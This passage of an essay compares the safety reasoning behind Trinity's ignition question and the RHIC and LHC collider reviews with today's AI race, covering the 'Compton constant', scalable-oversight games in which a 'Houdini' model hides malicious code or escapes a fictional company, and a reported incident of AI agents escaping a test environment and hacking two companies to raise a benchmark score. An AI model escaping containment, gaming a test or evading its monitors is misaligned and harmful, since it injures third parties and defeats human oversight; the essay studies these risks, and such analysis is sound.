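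### A best estimate and an upper bound

The strongest reply to Ord is that LA-602 was a deliberate upper bound, while the expected yield of Bravo was a best estimate. A best estimate should be too low about as often as it is too high, and errors in the same test series did go both ways, since the bomb called Koon fizzled.

Ord himself notes that scientists use the word "conservative" in two conflicting senses. In 1939 Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and take precautions. A bomb designer who is conservative in Fermi's sense predicts a low yield, which endangers people downwind if the actual yield is higher. LA-602 was conservative in Szilard's sense. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, so was the separate upper limit for Bravo, and the actual yield did not exceed it.

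An error as large as Bravo's could have overturned the argument about the Super's temperatures, but not the argument about the bomb that the physicists tested. Bravo's yield was about 2.5 times the usual estimate. If fusion had heated the air 2.5 times as fast as LA-602 assumed, the safety factor of 1.6 near 10 MeV would have fallen to about 0.64, and air that hot would have kept burning. But Trinity had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to heat enough air to that temperature, and an error of a factor of 2.5 in that figure would hardly have mattered. Even Frisch and Peierls, who had much less to go on, were wrong about the critical mass of uranium by a factor of only about a hundred, far too little to close that gap.

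The fallout forecast is a better precedent for Ord's worry than the yield calculation. It was an argument for safety, and the planners had deliberately made a pessimistic assumption. It failed because the danger came from a part of the cloud where they had not been pessimistic. Ord and colleagues warn that, for this reason, conservative estimates are not enough. A safety argument also has to be robust, still holding if the theory, the model or the arithmetic is wrong.

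LA-602 was more robust than the fallout forecast because it had several barriers, and a mistake in one would not necessarily have invalidated the others. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a fifth of the mistakes that invalidate the first argument also invalidate the second, both fail one time in 500. The barriers in LA-602 did share some assumptions. They all dealt with a fire started by heat and sustained by fusion, so they might all have failed to rule out an entirely different process. The same three people wrote them all. A separate team, as Ord proposed, would have made shared mistakes less likely.

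### How likely was disaster if they were wrong?

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so an error in Konopinski's calculation would not mean that the atmosphere could ignite. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* suggests that flawed proofs in mathematics seem to have true conclusions much more often than false ones, although the evidence is anecdotal.

Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand as the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, but only as an illustration, and they admit this is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. The table shows how much the result depends on this number, assuming a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, no risk if the argument is sound, and the 1945 world population of 2.3 billion.

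| Chance of ignition if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 23 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.02 |

To meet the limit of three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton, the chance of ignition if the calculation were flawed would have to be no more than three in 10,000.

For a fission bomb it was probably far lower, because stars already provided evidence for part of the argument. Many stars heavier than the Sun have centres at 20 to 40 million kelvin, roughly as hot as the inside of a fission bomb and much denser than air. They contain nitrogen, which in Bethe's pre-war theory helps them burn hydrogen slowly over millions of years. If nitrogen nuclei fused readily with each other at such temperatures, the nitrogen would soon be gone. So a mistake in the theory of tunnelling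 big enough to make Trinity dangerous should have shown up in the stars.

Asteroid impacts are weaker evidence, despite their enormous energy. An asteroid arriving at 20 kilometres a second can give each nitrogen nucleus it sweeps up about 29 electron-volts. At 30 million kelvin, a typical temperature inside a bomb, nuclei average nearly 4,000. Impacts therefore show that moderately heating a huge volume of air does not ignite it. Many cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit nitrogen nuclei with far more energy than a bomb could give them, but each heats too little air to test whether a fire would spread.

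Given the evidence from stars, one in a million seems a cautious estimate of the chance of ignition at Trinity if the argument against it was flawed. Even with a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, the total risk would be one in ten million, or 230 expected deaths. That is well within Compton's supposed limit. It is also roughly the level at which a month's delay to remove the risk would have been worthwhile, if future generations count. The same reasoning is much less reassuring about a huge Super, because ordinary stars are nowhere near 10 MeV and the Super's safety margin was thin.

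### What survivors can infer

The Earth has been through billions of years of impacts and hundreds of nuclear tests without igniting. Ord and colleagues describe a problem with treating such a record as evidence of safety, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. Even in a universe where planets were often destroyed, everyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived, and would see the same unbroken record as people in a safe universe.

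The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. If each had had an independent 10 per cent chance of igniting the air, the Earth's chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 1,200. An astronomer on another planet could treat the Earth's survival as strong evidence that the chance per test was much lower, but people on Earth have to be more careful, because they could not have lived to observe the other outcome.

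Philosophers disagree about how far to take this argument. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and all of them miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he could still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. By that reasoning, surviving the tests is some evidence that they were safe. The most cautious course is to look for evidence that a catastrophe would not have erased.

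The stars meet this condition, since people do not depend on the distant ones and would have noticed if they behaved differently. Saturn's moon Titan also meets it. Titan's atmosphere is mostly nitrogen and, near the ground, about four times as dense as Earth's. It has kept its nitrogen through billions of years of impacts, although those impacts are no hotter than the ones on Earth. Nuclear tests can also supply such evidence, because some nitrogen could burn without igniting the whole atmosphere. If air had been close to igniting, some explosions should have gained energy from burning nitrogen before the reaction stopped, and survivors could have measured that energy.

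## Particle colliders: the same question without a wartime rival

In 1999 physicists again had to say whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, this time in peacetime, when no enemy would have gained anything if they had waited a year. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC. The machine strips gold atoms down to their nuclei, sends them in both directions round a 2.4-mile ring at nearly the speed of light, and makes them collide. The collisions reach about 4 trillion degrees, some 250,000 times the temperature at the centre of the Sun, and break protons and neutrons into quarks. The physicists wanted to study matter as it was just after the Big Bang.

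Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the public alarm to the letters page of *Scientific American*. In July 1999 the magazine printed a reader's worry that RHIC might create black holes, with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed black holes but volunteered that the collider might make "strangelets", which he compared to ice-9, a substance that freezes the oceans in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. Wilczek added that a disaster was "not plausible", but reporters began to ask about it. By the end of the month Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

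### How a strangelet might eat the Earth

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally absent from nuclei. In very dense matter, some up and down quarks might turn into strange ones, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). A strangelet would be a small lump of matter containing all three kinds, but nobody has found one.

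In their 1999 report for Marburger, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a catastrophe. Strange matter would have to be stable without the pressure found inside a star. Even tiny lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest. The collider would have to be able to make such a lump. Finally, the stable form of strange matter would need a negative electric charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one.

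The charge matters because other nuclei would repel a positive strangelet, just as nitrogen nuclei in air repel each other. A negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that it would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about a third of a billionth of a gram. It might then consume the planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

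Busza and his colleagues thought this could not happen, mainly because a collider is unlikely to make a strangelet. Strangelets would be cold and dense, and the collisions are extremely hot. Using a model that fits how particles clump together at lower energies, with assumptions that favored strangelet production, they expected about one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which puts the chance of making even one dangerous strangelet at about 2 in 10³⁵.

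They considered the theory sufficient. Dar and colleagues, who worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reached the same conclusion about safety but did not think theory could settle the question. Both groups looked for similar collisions that had already occurred in nature.

### What the Moon's survival rules out

Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. Busza's group estimated that iron nuclei from space had hit iron in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times in 5 billion years, at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven machine. Write p for the chance that one such collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Many would break up in the lunar soil, so the group allowed for a survival rate a million times lower than at RHIC. That leaves about 10²² × p strangelets able to eat the Moon. Since the Moon is still there, this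 number is probably not much above 1, and

risk over ten years < 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or 2 in 100 billion. The result depends heavily on which natural collisions count as equivalent. Gold is far rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and collisions at RHIC's full energy are rarer than slower ones.

Dar and colleagues found a more serious gap. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the same strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and shatter. If collisions made only strangelets like this, the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe. The team then considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and eventually blow them up. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical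 galaxy, which limits p to about 10⁻¹⁹.

The table gives the bounds for ten years of running, using the revised figures for the Moon. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the world population of about 6 billion.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at lower energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
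| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold-like nuclei hitting iron at RHIC's energy | no useful limit | no useful limit |
| Supernovae, if a strangelet destroys a star quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, if it takes far longer | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Each row gives an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it. The bound is the highest risk that the evidence does not exclude, and the true risk could be zero in every row. A bound may be weak only because too few comparable collisions have occurred in nature, or because the physicists chose very pessimistic assumptions. If iron is as good as lead or gold at making strangelets, which both groups thought plausible, the supernova bound becomes far tighter.

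The lunar and supernova bounds are a check in case the theory is wrong, but they also depend partly on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for assumptions that might fail. If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei make dangerous strangelets, none of the lunar bounds hold. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, they could start consuming the Earth but would decay in space before reaching a star, so the supernova bound fails too. Busza's group accepted the second point in their revised paper and conceded that, under worst-case assumptions, observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit. Kent did not dispute the theoretical case against strangelets.

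### How small is small enough?

Dar and colleagues summed up their result by saying it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound on the risk was 2 in a billion per year. At that rate, 500 million years of running would produce one killer strangelet on average, which gives about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. They had described the time it might take to cause a disaster as a period of safety.

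Busza's group made a similar slip. The first version of their report implied lunar bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 for two of the cases, and they said these still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with the first figure. In the revised version, the group tightened the bounds tenfold, removed the reassuring words, and said they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable.

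Kent later guessed how they had gone wrong. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have met at least 10,000 strangelets capable of destroying it, so its survival rules out near-certainty. But at a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number falls to one and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, which makes its survival very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

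The first version of the paper by Busza and his colleagues called its bound on the risk comfortable, even though there was no war to win. That bound was more than 30 times as high as the three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton. Busza and his colleagues were relying on theory, though, and did not believe the risk was anywhere near the bound. A reader who doubted the theory and relied instead on the Moon's survival could take no comfort from the bound.

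Kent asked whether people would accept a risk's expected number of deaths if those deaths were certain. He thought it clear that RHIC would not have been approved if it were sure to kill 120 people, and he guessed that most people would accept something under ten. A limit of ten expected deaths corresponds to a risk of about 1.7 in a billion, which is about 1,800 times stricter than Compton's supposed limit.

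He then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which did not allow a risk above about one in a million per year of an accident that might kill around five people. Scaled up to the whole population, the same policy gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

Dar's main bound is about two million times higher. Kent also tried including future generations, roughly 10¹⁷ lives over the next billion years, and got 10⁻²² per year.

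Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population to test whether the bound was good enough by itself, and for that purpose it makes sense to suppose that the risk is as high as the bound allows. Álvaro De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd", and he would have been right if Kent had presented the resulting 120 deaths as a forecast.

A better objection is that nobody could show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, since the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger. Kent replied that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered RHIC's bounds a good deal. He also conceded that the benefits of physics might justify a higher limit. The laboratory, which had told the public that the risk was negligible, would then have to argue that it was worth taking.

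Some people at Brookhaven and CERN considered a different standard, the "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk might be tolerable if it is well below the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid big enough to threaten human survival hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent was unconvinced. He argued that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies anyway.

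### Who did the checking

All four members of Busza's panel had a professional interest in RHIC. Richard Posner, an American federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risk, noted that each either planned to take part in the programme or wanted its results for theoretical work. The Department of Energy, which owned the collider, also helped fund their research. Jack Sandweiss was well qualified to judge but not an outsider, because he had led Brookhaven's own search for strangelets, which found none. Robert Jaffe told a student newspaper that the safety question was "absurd" and that the director had to take it seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation.

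The CERN paper came from a different laboratory, but CERN was planning similar collisions in its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), so a finding that RHIC was dangerous would have threatened both machines. To their credit, Dar and colleagues wrote that their safety margin for CERN's own experiment was about 53,000 times smaller, and they advised further work. By the same worst-case reasoning, the smaller margin weakens the ten-year bound to roughly 1 in 1,000.

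By 2008, when the LHC was nearly ready, the main public worry was microscopic black holes. An earlier CERN study had relied on theory that they would evaporate at once, but one of the experts on that theory had since questioned it. CERN set up a new safety group of five members, all from its own theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, did the hardest work with an American colleague, Steven Giddings. They realised that black holes made by cosmic rays might shoot straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival was not enough to show that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. They found eight white dwarfs, very dense old stars, that should have trapped black holes made by cosmic rays and still exist.

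Giddings and Mangano worked carefully and looked for a weakness in CERN's own earlier case. But Johnson shows that the claims grew stronger as they moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the committee above it said that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger. Nobody had added evidence to justify the stronger wording.

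An outside astrophysicist, Rainer Plaga, then raised two objections and suggested that CERN increase the collider's energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano answered one objection within three weeks and did not address the other. John Ellis, another member of the safety group, told CERN staff that the best way to end the argument was "to get the LHC working". Running the collider could not have settled the argument, because on some assumptions a black hole would grow unnoticed for years. An electrical fault wrecked part of the machine before any collisions took place, and CERN restarted it at half its intended energy.

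### The courts and the agencies

Critics of the LHC sued in several countries, but no court ruled on whether it was safe. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity under its treaties. German plaintiffs tried to make their government use its CERN membership to stop the machine, lost, and appealed to the constitutional court. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, the *Scientific American* reader, argued that American funding obliged the US government to prepare an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that she had no jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

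RHIC belonged to the US government, so American courts had a clearer connection to it, but they had little legal basis for intervening. Johnson explains that federal agencies are immune from most lawsuits unless Congress has agreed otherwise. Congress passed the two relevant laws in 1946, the year of the Bikini tests. One allows people to sue over injuries, but it exempts an agency's policy judgements and offers only money afterwards, which would be useless if the Earth were destroyed. The other, on administrative procedure, deals mainly with how agencies make rules and decide cases, and hardly covers experiments they run themselves.

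Brookhaven therefore still decided for itself whether RHIC was safe. It had planned to run the collider for ten years, but by 2016 RHIC was in its fifteenth year, was also colliding copper and uranium nuclei, and could produce many times more collisions than its designers had intended. Johnson found no new safety assessment. The bounds on the risk rise in proportion to the number of collisions, so the published figures no longer covered the programme. Two Brookhaven physicists replied that the collisions so far had caused no problem. That does not rule out a strangelet, which might take years to grow.

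Johnson found the same weakness at NASA, which in 1999 sent the Cassini probe past the Earth with a plutonium power supply on board. NASA had estimated a 3 in a trillion chance that a software error would send the probe off course. Cassini passed safely that August. A few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some software used English units instead of metric ones.

Johnson wants courts to hear such cases. Judges could ask whether the experts had made elementary mistakes, ignored critics or had something to lose, even though they could not settle the physics of black holes. The statement about 500 million years would have been a good one to examine first.

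### What rivalry cannot explain

The war does explain the secrecy of 1945. Brookhaven and CERN published their arguments before the collisions began, so Kent could find the errors without a security clearance, and Busza's group corrected their paper within months. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could have checked the work of Bethe or Konopinski in this way.

But the correction had less effect than it should have. Kent understood that the government had based its approval of RHIC partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original report.

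Brookhaven also had time that the wartime physicists lacked. The collider's design dated from 1986, and Dar and colleagues trace the idea of stable strange matter back to 1971. Yet Busza's group knew of no earlier detailed study of what a dangerous strangelet might do, and they finished theirs in about two months, after the public had become alarmed. The Manhattan Project did better in this respect, because Teller raised the ignition question himself, three years before the first bomb test. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Johnson quotes, was not worried about the collider itself, but he compared the two reviews and called Brookhaven's "a work of public relations" because everyone knew beforehand what answer it was supposed to give.

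Neither Los Alamos nor Brookhaven had an agreed limit on acceptable risk, and both let people with a stake in the project decide whether the checking was good enough. Rivalry may make these failings worse, but it cannot be their only cause, since Brookhaven had them without a wartime rival.

Collider physicists had no military enemy, but they had other reasons to hurry and to sound certain. The US Congress had cancelled a giant collider in Texas after construction began, and Mangano said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting" for a chance to close the laboratory. A long public argument about the end of the world could have given them that chance. Colliders also compete with each other for discoveries and money.

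Kent proposed that laboratories agree on acceptable risks in advance, start the research long before an experiment, and bring in experts with nothing to gain from it. He also wanted one team to argue for safety and another to look for flaws, much as Ord later suggested for the bomb. When Kent looked for flaws himself, he found a danger that both earlier groups had dismissed. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth, but it might start a runaway reaction inside the Sun, and laboratories sometimes reuse detector parts in spacecraft. The chance is tiny, and the precaution only requires keeping track of the parts.

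## The AI race: how the episode is used and whether it fits

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research, in case that became necessary. About three-quarters of them worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, two American companies competing to build the most capable AI systems.

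*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of signatures and comments saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a comment by Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI. Zhao wrote that American companies could probably coordinate with each other, and that an arms race with China was the bigger threat. According to Zhao, people on the Manhattan Project thought they might "ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and tested the bomb anyway. Zhao feared that countries competing over AI would likewise take "terribly excessive safety risks".

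Zhao has the history partly wrong. The physicists' main fear was fusion in nitrogen, not oxygen. Before they exploded anything, they had also concluded that the air could not ignite. Others objected to Zhao in August 2026 that the physicists had settled the question and so had not gambled in the way AI companies might.

The objection is right about what the physicists believed, though it doesn't answer Ord's complaint that no outsider could check their work. Zhao mainly argued that rivalry makes people accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Trinity's fallout, which the people in charge knowingly risked, would have been a better example of this. Many people know the ignition story from Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023), in which Oppenheimer tells Groves shortly before the test that the chance of destroying the world is near zero. No record of such a conversation is known.

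Others draw on different parts of nuclear history. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming growth in AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Gao was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. That is closer to fission, where each generation of neutrons produces the next, than to atmospheric ignition. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the world avoided nuclear disaster in the eighty years after Trinity through statecraft, luck and some very narrow margins, even with the weapons under human command, and that it can't count on similar luck with a technology beyond human control.

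### The Compton constant

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do a calculation like the one before Trinity. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark said that companies building such systems must calculate this probability and that "we feel good about it" is not enough. He hopes that if several companies agree on a method, their results will create political pressure for safety rules.

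The name of Tegmark's constant repeats an old confusion between an estimate of risk and a limit on acceptable risk. Engels and colleagues call the story about Compton apocryphal, but they describe his figure as an estimate that led him to support the test. They also give it as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Buck's article, where it was a limit on acceptable risk. A company that calculated the constant would still have to decide how high a value to accept.

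The paper offers a first attempt at a method for "scalable oversight", the idea that weaker, trusted AI systems could supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Tegmark and his colleagues had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In one, Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, while a third model decides what happens. The other two are the party game Mafia and a debate in which the Guard judges which of two debaters is right.

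They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Houdini rated 400 points above the Guard wins ten of every eleven games. The team then used a public ranking of chatbots to measure how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, and extended the trend to stronger models.

People might be able to supervise a superintelligence in steps, with a trusted model checking one slightly stronger than itself, which could then check the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90 per cent chance each would all succeed only 59 per cent of the time. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent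 for Mafia, 10 per cent for hidden flaws in code and 9.4 per cent for the escape game. A judge who guessed in the debate would have been right half the time.

PC Gamer reports that Tegmark put the risk from a superintelligence at 90 per cent. That is close to the failure rate in three of the four games, which is probably where it comes from. The paper itself is more careful. It says that researchers must first apply the method to realistic settings, and that only then would the results serve as an estimate. (It also says that the "win probability" would give the chance of losing control, but this must mean Houdini's chance of winning, since the formula gives the Guard's.)

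A usable Compton constant would require much more. The models in these games misbehaved because the researchers told them to, whereas the worry is that a superintelligence might do so unprompted. A better test would train models to be adversarial. Outsiders could not do this with many of the companies' systems, but the companies could, which is one reason to ask them for the calculation. They would also have to say how much stronger the AI would be than its supervisors, because the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap grows. And they would need to know whether failures are independent, because multiplying the separate chances gives the wrong answer if every supervisor in the chain has the same blind spot.

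Tegmark's method extends a trend, so its result would be a best estimate, like the predicted yield of Castle Bravo, and not an upper bound like the one in LA-602. The closest equivalent to LA-602 would be an argument that supervision works even if the AI is as capable and hostile as it could plausibly be. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposed structure for arguing that a company can safely use an AI that may be working against it, but adds that nobody has yet demonstrated such a safety case.

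### Where the high numbers come from

Bethe thought ignition impossible, whereas estimates of the danger from AI are much higher and vary widely. Engels and colleagues report that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks building a superintelligence would probably lead to loss of control, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the chance is negligible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent at a *Fortune* conference in 2023.

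These figures are personal judgements, as are those in the best-known survey, which reached far more people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers depended partly on the wording.

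Both the survey and Amodei's figure predate the AI systems of 2026. More recent statements tend not to include numbers. In a comment on the July letter, Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that most industry leaders see "an uncomfortably high probability" of something going terribly wrong. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". This doesn't retract his earlier estimate, which did not assume that everyone would make the right choices.

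Taken at face value, a 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard for nuclear reactors that allows less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. A 10 per cent risk spread over ten years is about a hundred times that annual limit, and a damaged reactor core does not threaten the whole species.

The figures for ignition and AI are different kinds of number. Bethe had a calculation that his colleagues could check for mistakes, whereas someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent is reporting a degree of belief. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because nobody has a record of similar events, a theory that would yield a probability, or evidence that forecasters are good at this kind of question.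 This is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement, and an equally good reason not to trust anyone who puts the risk near zero. Experts also disagree about AI, whereas the theorists at Berkeley who saw Bethe's calculation in 1942 seem to have agreed within days.

### One fact of nature, or many ways to fail

The laws of physics determined whether a bomb could ignite the air, and building the bomb more carefully could not have changed the answer. Amodei thinks AI is different, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether people lose control of a system depends on how its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

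If he is right, the ignition story wrongly suggests that a good enough calculation could settle the question permanently and that the only way to reduce the risk is to stop. Neither is true of a danger that depends on how developers behave. Their behaviour is also much harder to predict than the cooling of hot air, especially when they are in a hurry.

AI could also cause a catastrophe in several unrelated ways. Amodei, the chief executive of an AI company, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In January 2026 he added authoritarian governments and AI companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Los Alamos physicists had several nuclear reactions to consider, but all of them needed heat and lost energy to the same radiation, so one argument dealt with most of them. By contrast, a method that keeps an AI under its owner's control does not stop the owner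 from misusing it.

Loss of control over AI is less precisely defined than ignition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls for "greater specificity and conceptual clarity." Physicists could define ignition as the point at which fusion heats air faster than radiation cools it. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, so it is hard to say which two quantities a safety factor would compare. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote in a comment on the July letter that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

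Some who signed the letter preferred other comparisons. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind compared AI to electricity, and Ullas Gargi of Meta suggested the ozone layer. The treaty that saved the ozone layer is an encouraging example of countries cooperating on a shared danger, but the damage was gradual and measurable, and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. Electricity has a wide range of uses, which the bomb lacked, but nobody worried that it might escape. Each analogy leaves out something important, and people tend to choose the one that supports the policy they already favour.

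### One test against many releases

Trinity was a single decision about a fixed fact. Once a fission bomb had exploded without igniting the air, another of the same kind posed hardly any new risk. An AI company, by contrast, releases one system after another, each more capable than the last. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. A safety argument for the earlier systems would have been little evidence that the later ones were safe.

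Engels and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how often the danger recurs as well as how large it is. If every occasion carries a probability p of permanently losing control, and the occasions come at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control after a time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

This gives a half-life, the time by which the chance of having kept control falls to 50 per cent:

t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

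The table assumes four risky releases a year.

| Risk per release | Half-life of human control |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 20 months |
| 1 per cent | 17 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 170 years |
| 3 in a million | 58,000 years |

A risk that sounds tolerable for a single test may be intolerable if taken repeatedly. The formula assumes that every release carries the same risk and that releases are independent. But the risk could fall as developers learn from experience, or rise as the systems become more capable.

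AI developers have one advantage over the physicists of 1945 because AI systems can fail on a small scale first. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test of cybersecurity skills. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its training as a result. Anthropic and others have disclosed similar but less serious incidents. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same flaws might take over much of the internet. This forecast is based on a real incident, whereas no one in 1945 had seen even a small amount of air ignite.

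### Companies instead of a secret laboratory

More than a thousand employees could criticise the AI race in public and keep their jobs, which nobody at Los Alamos could have done. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, and outsiders could investigate the escape.

The openness has limits, since a company's most capable system may be unreleased. This was the case in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had found security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. In his comment on the July letter, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI asked for more transparency about how companies train new systems and use them internally. His colleague Brandon Houghton warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work out of public view.

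Companies also have a financial motive that the wartime physicists lacked. According to Axios, roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so slowing down would be expensive for many people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is preparing to go public and is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. He doesn't think the people running the race should set its pace.

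The other difference is that no one is in charge of the AI race. Groves could have cancelled Trinity with one order. A company that stops training leaves its competitors free to continue. Companies that agree to stop together may break competition law, which is why Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government-led programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to race to artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work). The commission put this first among its recommendations. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI companies and top defence priority for their supplies.

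Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI assumes China would not interfere. China would have reason to interfere, since the Americans might succeed and dominate everyone else, or lose control of their AI and endanger everyone, including China. Enormous data centres are hard to hide and fairly easy to sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter any country from racing for sole control of superintelligence, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction".

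Their argument exposes a weakness in the commission's analogy, because the Manhattan Project depended on Germany not knowing about it. But deterrence, the nuclear analogy they offer instead, has its own problems. A government can count missiles and detect bomb tests, but it may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so it might attack too early or wait too long.

Another objection is that the race may be based on a misreading of China, as the race for the bomb came to be based on a misreading of Germany. When the commission's report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that it gave little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build general intelligence. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote in a comment on the July letter that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety. In November 2026, Amodei welcomed a new hotline between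 the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

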